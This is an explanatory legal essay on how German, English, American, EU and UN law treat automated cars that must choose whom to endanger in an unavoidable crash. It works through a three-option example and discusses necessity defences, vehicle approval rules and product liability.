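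Many German scholars also accept an unwritten excuse for people like Welzel's official, who sacrifice a few strangers to save many, though its limits are unclear. Some higher courts spared doctors punishment on similar grounds in the late 1940s, after trials over the murder of psychiatric patients, but the Federal Court of Justice has not made such a decision since.

Engländer thinks the programmer could also be excused, although he regards the programming as unlawful. Jan Joerden thinks the programmer would probably be culpable. Joerden has the better argument if the excuse exists because a sudden conflict of conscience can overwhelm anybody, since engineers have months to think and can take legal advice. German law has a separate excuse for unavoidable mistakes about the law, but a company would struggle to claim it when its lawyers could easily learn from published work that the question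 was in dispute.

### Permitted risk and the Aschaffenburg case

The most promising defence is permitted risk. Anyone who sells cars knows that some of them will kill people, yet selling them is not a crime, because society accepts the danger of traffic within certain rules. Mitsch notes that nobody questions whether making automated cars is legal, even though some will cause deaths that section 34 cannot justify. He agrees with Hilgendorf and several others that permitted risk explains this. Engländer, Joerden, Volker Erb, and Günther Sander and Jörg Hollering reject the explanation. Sander and Hollering even think somebody could be convicted of an intentional killing.

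Permitted risk is usually a defence to a charge of negligence. It covers deaths that remain after a company has taken reasonable care, and a death under option B looks different because the program specifies the manoeuvre that causes it. Supporters reply that the program reduces everyone's danger in advance. They compare it with a seat belt, which does more harm than good in about 1 per cent of accidents but saves many more people than it kills. The seat belt comparison has the same weakness as the Ethics Commission's comparison with vaccination, because option B does not protect people who are only ever on the pavement. Permitted risk is therefore a stronger justification for releasing a careful automated car than for choosing B.

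An ordinary safety system can also move danger from one person to others, as happened in 2012 in Alzenau, near Aschaffenburg in Bavaria. A driver had a stroke as his car was entering the town. He lost consciousness but kept hold of the wheel and pulled it to the right. The car would probably have stopped in the bushes, but its lane-keeping assistant steered it back onto the road. It continued into the town at high speed and killed a young woman and her child.

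Max Tauschhuber, a researcher at the RobotRecht centre in Würzburg, says in the Goethe-Institut's *A Question of Individual Cases?* that nobody could establish wrongdoing by the driver, because the stroke was unforeseeable. German criminal law requires personal fault, so there was no basis for convicting him. There seems to be no reported conviction of anyone at the manufacturer either. The law can, however, make people pay compensation for damage without fault.

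The Aschaffenburg case supports applying permitted risk to systems that normally save lives. The assistant followed a sensible rule, and nobody had programmed it to prefer the driver to pedestrians. For the same reasons, the case is a limited precedent for option B, where the engineers would have foreseen that the car would drive at a person on the pavement. The case is closer to the Cruise crash, in which a car following a rule about clearing the road injured somebody whom the rule's designers had not considered.

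### Necessity in English law

In English law, murder requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury. A jury may find that intention if the accused knew that death or serious injury was virtually certain. Prosecutors would struggle to prove this about one crash that might never happen, but less so if the company expected its fleet to meet the situation often. They could also charge an individual with gross negligence manslaughter, or a company under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. But both offences require an exceptionally bad failure of care, and a company could deny such a failure if it had carefully tested its rule and found that the rule reduced deaths.

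If the prosecution did prove murder, a defence of necessity would probably fail. The leading case is *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884). Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens were adrift with two others after a shipwreck and expected to starve. They killed one of their companions, who seemed about to die anyway, and ate him. The court convicted them of murder and sentenced them to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison. The outcome resembles Welzel's conclusion in that the killing remained wrong even though the state showed mercy.

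The Court of Appeal made an exception in *Re A* (2001), which concerned conjoined twins. The stronger twin was keeping the weaker one alive, and doctors expected both to die within six months if they stayed joined. Separating them would certainly kill the weaker twin but give the stronger one a 94 per cent chance of survival. The court authorised the operation, and Lord Justice Brooke relied explicitly on necessity.

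Santoni de Sio (2017), in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, identifies three features that made the killing in *Re A* permissible. The weaker twin was unintentionally preventing the other's survival. She would have died soon in any case. A public authority gave permission after examining the facts and hearing experts. Under option B, the bystander threatens nobody and would otherwise live, and no judge has approved the swerve. An Act of Parliament could provide the approval, but not the other two features.

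*Re A* still matters to programmers because it shows that planning a killing does not always rule out a defence of necessity. Some courts have treated necessity as an excuse for people whose will gives way under pressure. In the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster, for example, passengers forced a man off a rope ladder because he was blocking their escape. Santoni de Sio points out that if the defence rested entirely on panic, it could never cover a program written in advance. But the surgeons in *Re A* were not panicking, and the court permitted the operation they had planned.

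Santoni de Sio imagines a case in which a program might meet the standard of *Re A*. Six vehicles are about to fall off a high bridge. One of them, out of control with only a toddler inside, is about to push the other five over. The automated car can save those five only by ramming the toddler's vehicle off the bridge. Its programmer, Aisha, anticipated such a situation and programmed it to do this. A court might acquit Aisha because the toddler would die anyway and is in the vehicle that threatens everyone else.

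Aisha could add that she aimed at nobody in particular, since she did not know who would be in the other vehicle. Santoni de Sio thinks this might protect her from a charge of intentional murder, but not from a charge of manslaughter or, where the law recognises *dolus eventualis*, of murder on that basis. He concludes that manufacturers could not easily justify programming cars to target bystanders to prevent other harm.

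Santoni de Sio hopes that legal principles can guide people who disagree about morality. In *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions*, Geoff Keeling objects that the proposal fails to do this because it rests on principles that a utilitarian can reject. Keeling's objection seems right as a point about moral agreement, but it would not help a utilitarian engineer in court, where a judge can apply *Dudley and Stephens* without persuading the engineer that it is correct.

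### The Model Penal Code

American law offers more support for option B, at least on paper. The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a pattern for state legislation. Its necessity defence, section 3.02, justifies conduct that a person believes necessary to avoid a harm greater than the one the offence is meant to prevent. The official commentary treats lives as equal in value and allows their number to count, so a person who kills one to save several may have a defence. The section also does not require the danger to be immediate, so the programmer avoids one of the main difficulties that German law presents.

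An engineer could therefore argue that option B replaces 0.60 expected deaths with 0.40. A court would still have to accept that an expected saving of 0.20 deaths makes the swerve the lesser evil, and the commentary is easiest to apply when the deaths are certain. The engineer would also have to show that the swerve was necessary. If the company had negligently programmed the car to take the bend too fast, section 3.02 would not protect it against a charge of negligent homicide.

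The number of lives a rule saves might matter even before the question of necessity arises. Under the Code, recklessness means consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". An engineer with good evidence that the rule saves lives can argue that the risk was justifiable, and so deny having committed the offence.

But the Code is not law, and few states have adopted section 3.02 as written. Kentucky's version excludes intentional homicide, and Missouri's excludes murder. In Wisconsin, necessity only reduces first-degree intentional homicide to second-degree. New York requires an emergency in which injury is about to occur, which raises the problem of timing again. A company selling the same software across the United States could therefore have a plausible defence in one state and none in another.

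### Who is exposed

In Germany, the criminal risk falls on individuals, because companies cannot commit crimes there, although authorities can fine them. An engineer who programs a car to take option B could be prosecuted, and so could a manager who knowingly approves it. A prosecution for intentional killing would be a test case, with respected scholars on both sides. Option A carries less criminal risk, since even Engländer and Joerden do not object to a car that does not redirect the danger. Its designers could still be charged with negligence if the car had been driving too fast for the bend.

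Users can also risk prosecution. Tauschhuber gives the example of a parking assistant that injures a child because its dirty sensors didn't detect the child. The system is supposed to park by itself, but a careful driver would have thought of dirty sensors and of children playing nearby, so using the system doesn't automatically protect the driver.

American prosecutors have already had to decide whether to charge a user or a company. In 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. A prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. The driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The case suggests that prosecutors find it easier to charge the person in the car than to trace a death to a design decision, although it concerned attention to the road rather than a choice between victims.

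Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deliberately changes this. It defines a "user-in-charge" as a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so. While an authorised car is driving itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence because of how it drives. If the car swerved and killed a bystander, the user would be immune from a charge of causing death by dangerous driving. The immunity does not cover matters such as insurance, and it ends if the car properly asks the user to take over and the user does not do so in time. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

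The Act does not give engineers or managers the same immunity, so the ordinary law of homicide still applies to them. It also creates offences for companies that give regulators false safety information or withhold information they must disclose, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or suffers serious injury as a result. A company that hid option B from the regulator could be guilty of such an offence even if choosing B was not itself a crime.

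## What traffic law and vehicle regulations require

Criminal courts judge a crash after it happens, but a legislature could use vehicle regulations to decide, before a car reaches the road, whether a manufacturer may build in option B. Germany and the European Union have clauses about unavoidable harm. These clauses forbid ranking people by personal characteristics and putting occupants first, but they do not settle whether a car may be programmed to consider how many lives are at risk.

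### Germany's act and decree

In 2017 Germany permitted automated driving functions in cars that still had a driver. Its Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021 covered level 4 vehicles, which may run without a driver in designated areas. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve certain manoeuvres, but could not intervene usefully in the second before a crash. The vehicle therefore needs its own accident-avoidance system. Section 1e(2) no. 2 of the Road Traffic Act lists what the system must do, and a decree of June 2022 added a further requirement.

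| Provision | What it demands | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1e(2) no. 2(a) | The system's design must avoid and reduce harm | Whether to reduce the total or each person's share |
| Section 1e(2) no. 2(b) | If the car must damage one legal interest or another, human life has the highest priority | What to do when lives are at risk on every path |
| Section 1e(2) no. 2(c) | If the car must endanger one life or another, it may not weight them further by personal characteristics | What a personal characteristic is, and whether numbers count |
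| 2022 decree | Protecting people outside must not be subordinated to protecting occupants | Whether people outside may come first |

Kirchmair points out that parliament enacted the ban in the Ethics Commission's Rule 9 on weighing victims' personal characteristics, but not its ban on offsetting victims against one another. The act also does not require a car to protect the larger group. Section 1e therefore allows a manufacturer to sell a car whether or not it is programmed to consider the number of lives at risk.

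A manufacturer could infer from the omission that parliament knew of the proposed ban and chose not to enact it, so counting lives is allowed. Or parliament may have seen no need to repeat a constitutional prohibition. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, find it plausible that the act follows a Kantian view, given the Commission's report and the Constitutional Court's rulings. A cautious manufacturer would assume the same, because an ordinary statute cannot authorise what the constitution forbids. But if von Ungern-Sternberg is right that the constitution permits minimising deaths, nothing in the act prohibits it.

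The decree's addition, known as the "Mercedes rule", responds to the company representative's 2016 remark about putting occupants first. It applies only when the occupants are in danger and the car can save them only by endangering somebody else's life. Nyholm and Smids give an example that fits: a truck heads for a car with five passengers, and the only way out is across a pavement with a pedestrian on it. The decree forbids the car from swerving on the ground that the five are its passengers, but does not clearly forbid it from swerving on the ground that they outnumber the pedestrian. In the three-option case, the passenger is safe unless the car steers into the barrier, so the Mercedes rule arguably does not apply.

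### What counts as a personal characteristic

Kriebitz and colleagues criticise the act for not defining personal characteristics. They give the example of a car that must hit either a jaywalker or somebody obeying the law, and doubt that obedience to the law is comparable to ethnicity, age or gender. If obedience does count as a personal characteristic, the Munich planner may not use its responsibility discount in Germany when lives are at stake; otherwise, the discount is lawful there.

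Other facts that a planner might use are just as hard to classify:

| Fact | Is it a personal characteristic? |
|---|---|
| Age, sex | Yes, on any reading |
| Number of people on a path | Probably not, since it describes a group |
| Being on foot or in a car | Probably not, since it changes from hour to hour |
| Wearing a helmet | Unclear: it is equipment, but it belongs to one person |
| Using a wheelchair | Probably, if the term includes physical constitution, as in Rule 9 |
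| Breaking a traffic rule | Disputed |

It is also unclear how much danger triggers the ban on using personal characteristics. In the German text, letter (b) concerns damage to legal interests (*Schädigung*), while letter (c) concerns danger to human life (*Gefährdung*), so the ban applies even if nobody is certain to die. But overtaking a cyclist also puts a small risk on one person or another. If that were enough to trigger the ban, a car could not slow down more for a child than for an adult, which hardly anyone would want. The word "unavoidable" narrows the ban a little, because a car can usually wait behind the cyclist. The act gives no figure, so an engineer still has to decide at what level of risk the software must stop using the child's age.

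### The European Union's approval rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. It covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, as well as automated valet parking. It doesn't cover a private car that can drive itself anywhere. Annex II contains the relevant requirements:

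- **Point 1.1.2(d)**: the ADS must give the highest priority to protecting human life.
- **Point 1.3**: it must obey the traffic rules of the country where it is driving.
- **Point 2.1.1**: when it detects a risk of collision, it must brake or steer to prevent any crash that was reasonably foreseeable, and must "minimise risks" to the safety of its occupants and of "other road users".
- **Point 2.1.1.1**: if it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not apply "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".
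- **Point 2.1.1.2**: it must not subordinate human life outside the vehicle to human life inside.
- **Point 2.1.2**: its strategy "should" take account of how vulnerable the road users involved are.

The clauses on personal characteristics and occupants closely resemble the German ones. But point 2.1.1.2 has no condition about occupants being in danger, so, unlike the Mercedes rule, it clearly covers the three-option case.

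Point 2.1.2 raises a difficulty that the German act does not, because vulnerability often depends on personal characteristics such as age. The two points are compatible if vulnerability means a person's position in traffic, such as on foot, on a bicycle or in a car. The harm formula used by Geisslinger and colleagues would then comply, but a formula with a separate coefficient for people over 70 would not.

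*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but left the clauses on unavoidable harm unchanged. It mainly concerns valet parking. Until then, a manufacturer could register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type a year in the Union. The amendment is a step towards lifting that cap for parking systems, but keeps it for passenger services and deliveries.

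Under the new rules, a car that is parking itself may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with a person or object in its path. At that speed, with the braking assumed earlier for a dry road, it stops in about 4.5 metres. Because the car can stop in such a short distance, the European Commission was able to require that it hit nobody, instead of regulating whom it hits. This is the engineers' answer to the dilemma, and it is a good one for car parks. It cannot replace a rule for faster traffic, because people would not accept a 30 km/h limit on every road.

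### The three-option case under the European text

The duty to "minimise risks" can be read as an instruction to choose the option with the lowest total risk to everyone, which is option B. The regulation's definition of unreasonable risk supports this reading. It defines it as an "overall level of risk" for occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations, and an overall level combines the risks to different people.

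There are also good arguments against B. The plural "risks" could mean that the car should keep each person's risk low, which favours option A. The regulation also describes a "minimal risk manoeuvre" as one aimed at "minimising risks in traffic" by bringing the vehicle to a safe stop, which doesn't involve adding up casualties. Point 2.1.1 may simply be a technical requirement to brake and steer well.

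The duty to obey traffic rules also counts against B where national law forbids driving on the pavement and makes no exception for emergencies. Like all EU law, the regulation must also be compatible with the Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose first article declares human dignity inviolable. A German lawyer could argue from this that "minimise risks" cannot be read as permission to redirect danger at a bystander. But the lawyer would have to persuade judges from countries where dignity has not been understood to forbid weighing lives against each other.

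The regulation's phrase "other road users" includes pedestrians, but it may not include somebody standing on the pavement outside a café. Its drafters probably did not intend this gap. If the phrase does exclude the bystander, the duty in point 2.1.1 does not cover the risk to that person, and option B appears to carry no risk. The bystander would then have the least protection, despite having the strongest claim to it. An approval authority would surely reject this reading, and could cite the priority for human life in point 1.1.2(d), which is not limited to road users.

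The ban on favouring occupants excludes every setting of the ethical knob above *x* = 0.5, where the passenger's life counts for more than a stranger's, but it does not change the decision in this case. At *x* = 0.5, swerving at the bystander (option B) scores 0.20 and hitting the barrier (option C) scores 0.25, so the car takes the lower score and swerves at the bystander. A car set to *x* = 0.6 does the same. The ban would change the decision if the barrier carried a risk of 0.30 instead of 0.50. The car set to 0.5 would then hit the barrier, while the car set to 0.6 would still choose the pavement, with a score of 0.16 against 0.18.

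It is less clear whether option A breaks this clause. Braking spares the passenger a risk of 0.50 and leaves the people crossing with a total risk of 0.60. Braking would be unlawful if the software rejected the barrier because it gave the passenger more weight. If the software brakes in every emergency, it has not ranked anybody, although the people crossing are in the same danger. The legality of the manoeuvre may therefore depend on how the software selected it.

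Taking vulnerability into account could even lead to option C. If a manufacturer gives the risk to people on foot more than 1.25 times the weight of the risk to people in cars, the pavement scores more than 0.50 and the car hits the barrier.

| How a manufacturer reads Annex II | Option |
|---|---|
| Add up everyone's risk equally | B |
| Keep the highest individual risk as low as possible | A |
| Stay within traffic rules and brake | A |
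| Add up risks, with extra weight for people on foot | C |

No court seems to have ruled on the point. No clause clearly excludes any of these programs, so a manufacturer could defend any of them before an approval authority, and in practice the manufacturer chooses which to use.

### What an approval authority can find out

The authority could at least find out what the manufacturer has chosen. To apply for approval under the 2022 regulation, the manufacturer must describe how the ADS works in an emergency, set out the safety concept, and explain which critical scenarios it selected for testing. But the manufacturer also defines the criteria for an acceptable remaining risk, and it does not have to state whom the car endangers when harm is unavoidable.

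A single test would rarely reveal a forbidden preference for a car's occupants. In the original three-option case, the impartial car and the selfish car both swerve onto the pavement, so an inspector would have to vary the risks until the two cars behaved differently. Such testing may be the only way to detect favouritism in a learned system like Tesla's, which has no explicit weight on occupants' safety to inspect.

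The European Commission requires the automated driving system to record when an emergency operation starts, when the car detects a collision, and when it intentionally crosses a lane shortly before one. Each entry includes the time, the position and the software version. After a crash, investigators could therefore establish that a car swerved and which software version it was running. The required data do not include the paths that the planner rejected or the risks it estimated for them, so investigators would have to reconstruct the choice by simulation.

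Kriebitz and colleagues want companies to report more about their cars' performance and accident patterns. They also warn that published details can help hackers, and think the act does not resolve this tension between transparency and safety. The risk of hacking is a good reason not to publish source code, but a much weaker reason to conceal whether a car's software takes the number of lives at risk into account, since an attacker gains little from knowing that.

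Point 2.1.5 requires the ADS, after a collision, to aim to stop the car and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which point 5.1 describes as coming to a standstill in the safest possible place, given the traffic and infrastructure. The Cruise car that dragged a woman in San Francisco was also moving to reach a safer place. Under the European text, its software should have stopped the car and checked itself before resuming normal driving, but a minimal risk manoeuvre is not normal driving, so a manufacturer could make the same mistake while believing that it complied.

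### The United Nations instruments

On 24 June 2026 WP.29, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules, approved two instruments on automated driving. It needed two because countries regulate cars differently. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise one another's type approvals. The matching Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

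In early December 2026, Regulation No. 185 is still legally a draft. In a formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do so, and it cannot enter into force before the six months end. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, which was too early for this regulation. The Global Technical Regulation also needs further steps, because each country decides through its own procedures whether to adopt it.

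The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes two relevant requirements from the draft Global Technical Regulation. The car's driving "shall not cause a collision", and when a collision is unavoidable, the ADS "shall aim to mitigate its severity". None of the driving requirements that Sidley quotes mentions personal characteristics, occupants or the number of people at risk. The collision wording probably survived in the companion regulation. *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises the changes made to that regulation between April and June. It lists changes to numbering, fallback requirements and data recording, but none to the collision clause.

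This text supports option A slightly more than the European one does. A car that swerves onto the pavement causes a collision with somebody who was safe, which sounds like a breach of the duty not to cause a collision. "Its severity" also seems to mean the severity of the collision that the car cannot avoid, and braking reduces that. A defender of B can answer that the car can avoid the people crossing, so all it cannot avoid is hitting somebody, and that a crash is more severe if it injures three people. But "aim to mitigate" is a weaker demand than "minimise", so a manufacturer whose car brakes hard could hardly be in breach.

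The UN instruments rely less on such clauses than on a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system and must monitor and report on their cars after release. According to UN News, an ADS must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Sidley notes that the draft sets no numerical performance requirements. A safety case would be a natural place to explain what the car does when it cannot avoid harm, but a manufacturer could show a low overall risk without addressing such rare events.

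Guidance may make the clauses more precise. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum may adopt a guidance document in March 2027. Another GlobalAutoRegs entry (2026) lists how an ADS should perform in critical situations among the matters the document covers. Governments could use it to explain whose injuries count towards severity, if they can agree.

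The experts have already disagreed about who counts as a road user. In May 2026 a representative of Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition. According to the meeting report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the draft already treated animals as relevant to driving, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question. Germany's act avoids it by giving human life the highest priority, so an animal could never outweigh a person. If the term "road users" included animals, a duty to minimise risks to all road users would need a similar ranking.

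### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has no clause on unavoidable harm. It relies on the comparison with careful and competent human drivers, and requires the government's safety principles to aim for roads that are safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles. The government published draft principles in June 2026 and consulted on them until 9 September.

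The comparison with human drivers works well for ordinary driving, where we know what a careful driver does at a junction. It does not decide the three-option case, because careful drivers with a second to react might brake or swerve, and a court would be reluctant to blame them for either. Traffic rules do not exclude option B either. The Highway Code forbids driving on the pavement except to reach property or in an emergency, and three people in the road are an emergency. If the standard means average safety across all driving, a manufacturer could meet it with any of the three options, because such cases are too rare to affect the average.

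American federal law has no rule on this either. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues binding vehicle standards, but by law these must be specific and objective, and a duty to reduce the severity of a crash would be hard to express in that form. The agency's 2016 federal policy listed ethical considerations among fifteen areas that manufacturers should address in a voluntary safety assessment, but the guidance that replaced it in 2017 left out the ethical considerations.

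In January, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited comments on the UN draft and named four topics: technical merit, compatibility with American standards, effects on innovation, and supporting data. The list did not include whom a car may endanger. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the UN text as regulation. In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390), which would expand the agency's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. Until Congress or the agency acts, manufacturers have to work from state traffic law and the duty of care, as D'Amato and colleagues do.

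China's rules may go further than the UN text. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative told the UN working party in January that the country's own regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions. If those provisions cover only testing or data, they would leave the choice of whom to harm as open in China as it is elsewhere.

### The case for leaving the question open

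A legislature may have good reasons not to say whether a car should count the people it would harm. Kirchmair suggests that the German parliament did not legislate on this because the Ethics Commission could not agree, and he finds this understandable given German history, the Kantian tradition and the guarantee of dignity. A law that required option B, the swerve into a bystander, might well have failed before the Constitutional Court. It would also have made the swerve lawful, and on Mitsch's reasoning the bystander would then have no right of self-defence against the car. A law that forbade counting would have stopped a car from steering towards one child instead of three when all of them were in its path, and even Hilgendorf thinks the car should steer towards the one.

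Another reason is that parliaments have time. Kriebitz and colleagues describe the act as a proof of concept, mainly for public and corporate transport in designated areas, and accept that dilemmas are not yet urgent there. The European cap of 1,500 registrations a year also makes dilemmas less urgent by limiting the number of vehicles. While there are few of them, parliaments can wait for better evidence on how often false alarms occur, which strongly affects whether a rule like option B saves lives.

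Kriebitz and colleagues nevertheless want a clear statement on numbers. They argue that when ethics has no unambiguous answer, companies lack the moral legitimacy to derive one from fundamental norms, and a public body should decide. They add in a footnote that it would be unconstitutional for companies to set such preferences. This is a strong objection to leaving the question open permanently, but a weaker one to a delay of a few years, provided that the authorities know what the cars do in the meantime.

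Kirchmair's objection concerns other countries more than Germany. Surveys show that most people want cars to save the larger group, and the reasons that may explain the German compromise do not exist elsewhere to the same extent. He therefore denies that the act is a model for Europe or the United States. The European Union has nonetheless adopted very similar clauses, which now apply in countries whose constitutions contain no comparable guarantee of dignity. The survey evidence shows that lawmakers in these countries cannot simply assume the German reasons for silence apply to them, though it doesn't show that they should require option B, since respondents mostly judged cases in which deaths were certain and many opposed making such a rule compulsory.

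The law's silence also gives manufacturers a reason to choose option A. An engineer who programs option B in Germany cannot cite a clause that authorises it, while option A is legally safer and protects the paying passenger. A company that wants to use the same software throughout Europe has good reason to follow the strictest country's rules. Most cars will therefore probably brake in their lane, although neither the German act nor the European regulation requires it.

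## Who is liable when the rule works as designed

A victim's family may sue the manufacturer whichever option it builds in. Suppose it chose option B and a bystander died on the pavement. The car worked as designed. It detected the three people crossing, estimated the risks correctly and took the path the manufacturer had approved.

Such a claim is harder to judge than one about a malfunction. When brakes fail or software misreads a sensor, a court can compare what the car did with what its makers intended. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise told the regulator that its car should have stayed where it was. The car that hit the bystander did what its makers intended, so the family has to show that the makers should have intended something else. The family is alleging a design defect, which in product liability law means a fault in the product's plan. Every unit shares that fault, so a company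 that loses such a case has reason to change its whole fleet.

The manufacturer cannot escape liability simply by blaming the people who stepped into the road. Webb (2016), in *Products Liability and Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguishes defects that cause a crash from those that worsen the injuries. American courts have held carmakers liable for needlessly severe injuries since the late 1960s, even when somebody else caused the crash.

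### The tests for a design defect

American states use versions of two tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and in many states the claimant must also identify a reasonable alternative design that would have been safer. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's supreme court allowed claimants to win on either test. For the risk-utility test, it required the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its dangers.

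Bystanders can sue too, even though they didn't buy the car. The same court held in 1969 that they need at least as much protection as buyers because, unlike buyers, they can't inspect the product beforehand.

The consumer expectations test probably favours option A. People on a pavement expect cars to stay off it, passengers don't expect their car to drive into a barrier, and people in the road expect an approaching car to brake. But one of the people crossing could say they expected a computer to find a way round them. Since 1994 California has reserved this test for cases in which jurors can judge from everyday experience how safe a product should be, and few jurors have any experience of the three-option case.

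Under the risk-utility test, by contrast, a victim must do more than point to another rule that would have spared them, which every victim can do. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law also requires that the alternative not introduce other dangers that are as great or greater.

| Installed rule | Who sues | Total risk under that rule | Total risk under the alternatives |
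|---|---|---|---|
| A | the family of a person crossing | 0.60 | 0.40 (B), 0.50 (C) |
| B | the bystander's family | 0.40 | 0.60 (A), 0.50 (C) |
| C | the passenger's family | 0.50 | 0.60 (A), 0.40 (B) |

Only the bystander's family cannot point to a rule that would cause less total harm. On this reading, American product liability law is hardest on bystanders, the people German criminal lawyers most want to protect.

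The family still has good arguments. A design must be judged with its errors included, so their lawyers would ask how often the software swerves for people who aren't there. If false alarms are common enough, braking is the safer design overall. The lawyers could also challenge the car's speed instead of the rule. A car that had taken the bend slowly enough to stop would have spared all five people and made the trip only a few seconds longer. Any of the victims could propose that alternative design, and a jury would find it much easier to assess than a formula for choosing between victims.

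### What each rule would cost

Casey (2017) argues in *Amoral Machines* that people debating the morality of such machines overlook how legal incentives shape the behaviour of profit-maximising firms. A firm that cared only about money would compare expected damages. If each death cost it $10 million, the expected cost each time the case arose would be $6 million for option A (0.60 × $10 million), $4 million for B and $5 million for C. Liability would then push the firm towards B without anyone having to accept a moral theory.

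This assumes that every family recovers the full amount. Gurney (2016), in *Crashing into the Unknown*, defines a "crash-optimization algorithm" as the method a car uses to determine who or what to hit, and examines it under tort and criminal law. He expects society to want such an algorithm to minimise harm "regardless of who is at fault". But most American states reduce damages if the victim was careless, so the families of people who ran out recklessly would recover less than a bystander's family. Option A becomes cheaper than B once they receive less than two-thirds of what the bystander's family would.

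Juries may also add to the bystander's award. The liability system punishes "sins of commission" more severely than omissions, according to an interview published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015). If steering at a bystander cost the company $15 million and failing to avoid somebody in the road cost $10 million, A and B would be equally expensive.

The assumption that every death costs the same is also wrong, because compensation for a wrongful death usually equals the earnings and household services that the family has lost (Viscusi, 2015, *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*). If the people crossing are low-paid and their families would receive $1 million each, while the bystander's family would receive $4 million, option A costs $0.6 million and option B costs $1.6 million. The firm then saves money by braking, although more people are likely to die.

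The German and European bans on weighing personal characteristics aim to prevent this, and would cover software that estimated a person's income. They might not cover a planner trained to keep insurance claims low. Crashes in poorer districts would have cost insurers less, so the planner could learn to accept more risk there without any information about individuals.

A regulator could remove the incentive by using one value for everybody. Economists already have such a figure, the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people want in return for a small risk of death. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $910 a year for a job with a one-in-10,000 annual risk of dying, together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death, the figure the US Department of Transportation was using in 2015. Viscusi estimates this is about ten times a typical worker's lost earnings, so firms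 that plan around court awards put far too little value on safety.

### The Pinto memo

A company that writes such calculations down may have to pay punitive damages, which American courts can add to compensation to punish and deter. The classic warning is the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981). In May 1972 a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto's fuel tank burst and its interior filled with flames. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived but was severely disfigured.

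Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank could rupture at about 20 miles an hour. Changes costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 miles an hour. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the reduced award, finding evidence that Ford had balanced "human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

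Gray's heirs received $559,680, less than a quarter of Grimshaw's compensation. A car programmed to minimise damages might therefore kill somebody rather than leave them badly injured, which is a strong reason not to measure harm by expected damages.

The public remembers the case for a different document, a cost-benefit analysis that valued each death at $200,000 and compared $137.5 million in costs, at $11 a vehicle, with $49.6 million in benefits. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford had waited eight years to improve the car because an internal cost-benefit analysis, which put a dollar value on human life, showed that earlier changes would be unprofitable.

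As Viscusi points out, that memo dealt with fires after rollovers, not with the accident that injured Grimshaw. Ford had prepared it in response to a safety rule that the federal regulator was considering, and the regulator had itself published a figure of about $200,000 per death in 1972. To describe what Ford's managers knew, the California Court of Appeal relied on other evidence, including company reports from 1970 and 1971. The 1971 report discussed how much Ford would save by postponing even minimal improvements, so the court did have evidence that Ford had traded safety for money, although the popular story misdescribes the memo.

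The Pinto's safety record is also less clear than its reputation suggests. According to figures in *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), it had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million cars, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally. Its overall death rate was below the average for subcompacts in both 1975 and 1976. Another analysis found that Pintos had about 22 per cent more deaths in rear-end fires than comparable cars, though the comparison group included Volkswagen Beetles, which had no fuel tank at the back. A car can be as safe as its rivals overall and still have a defect that kills particular people. Similarly, a manufacturer that chose option B could have a fleet with an excellent safety record and still have its design condemned by a jury.

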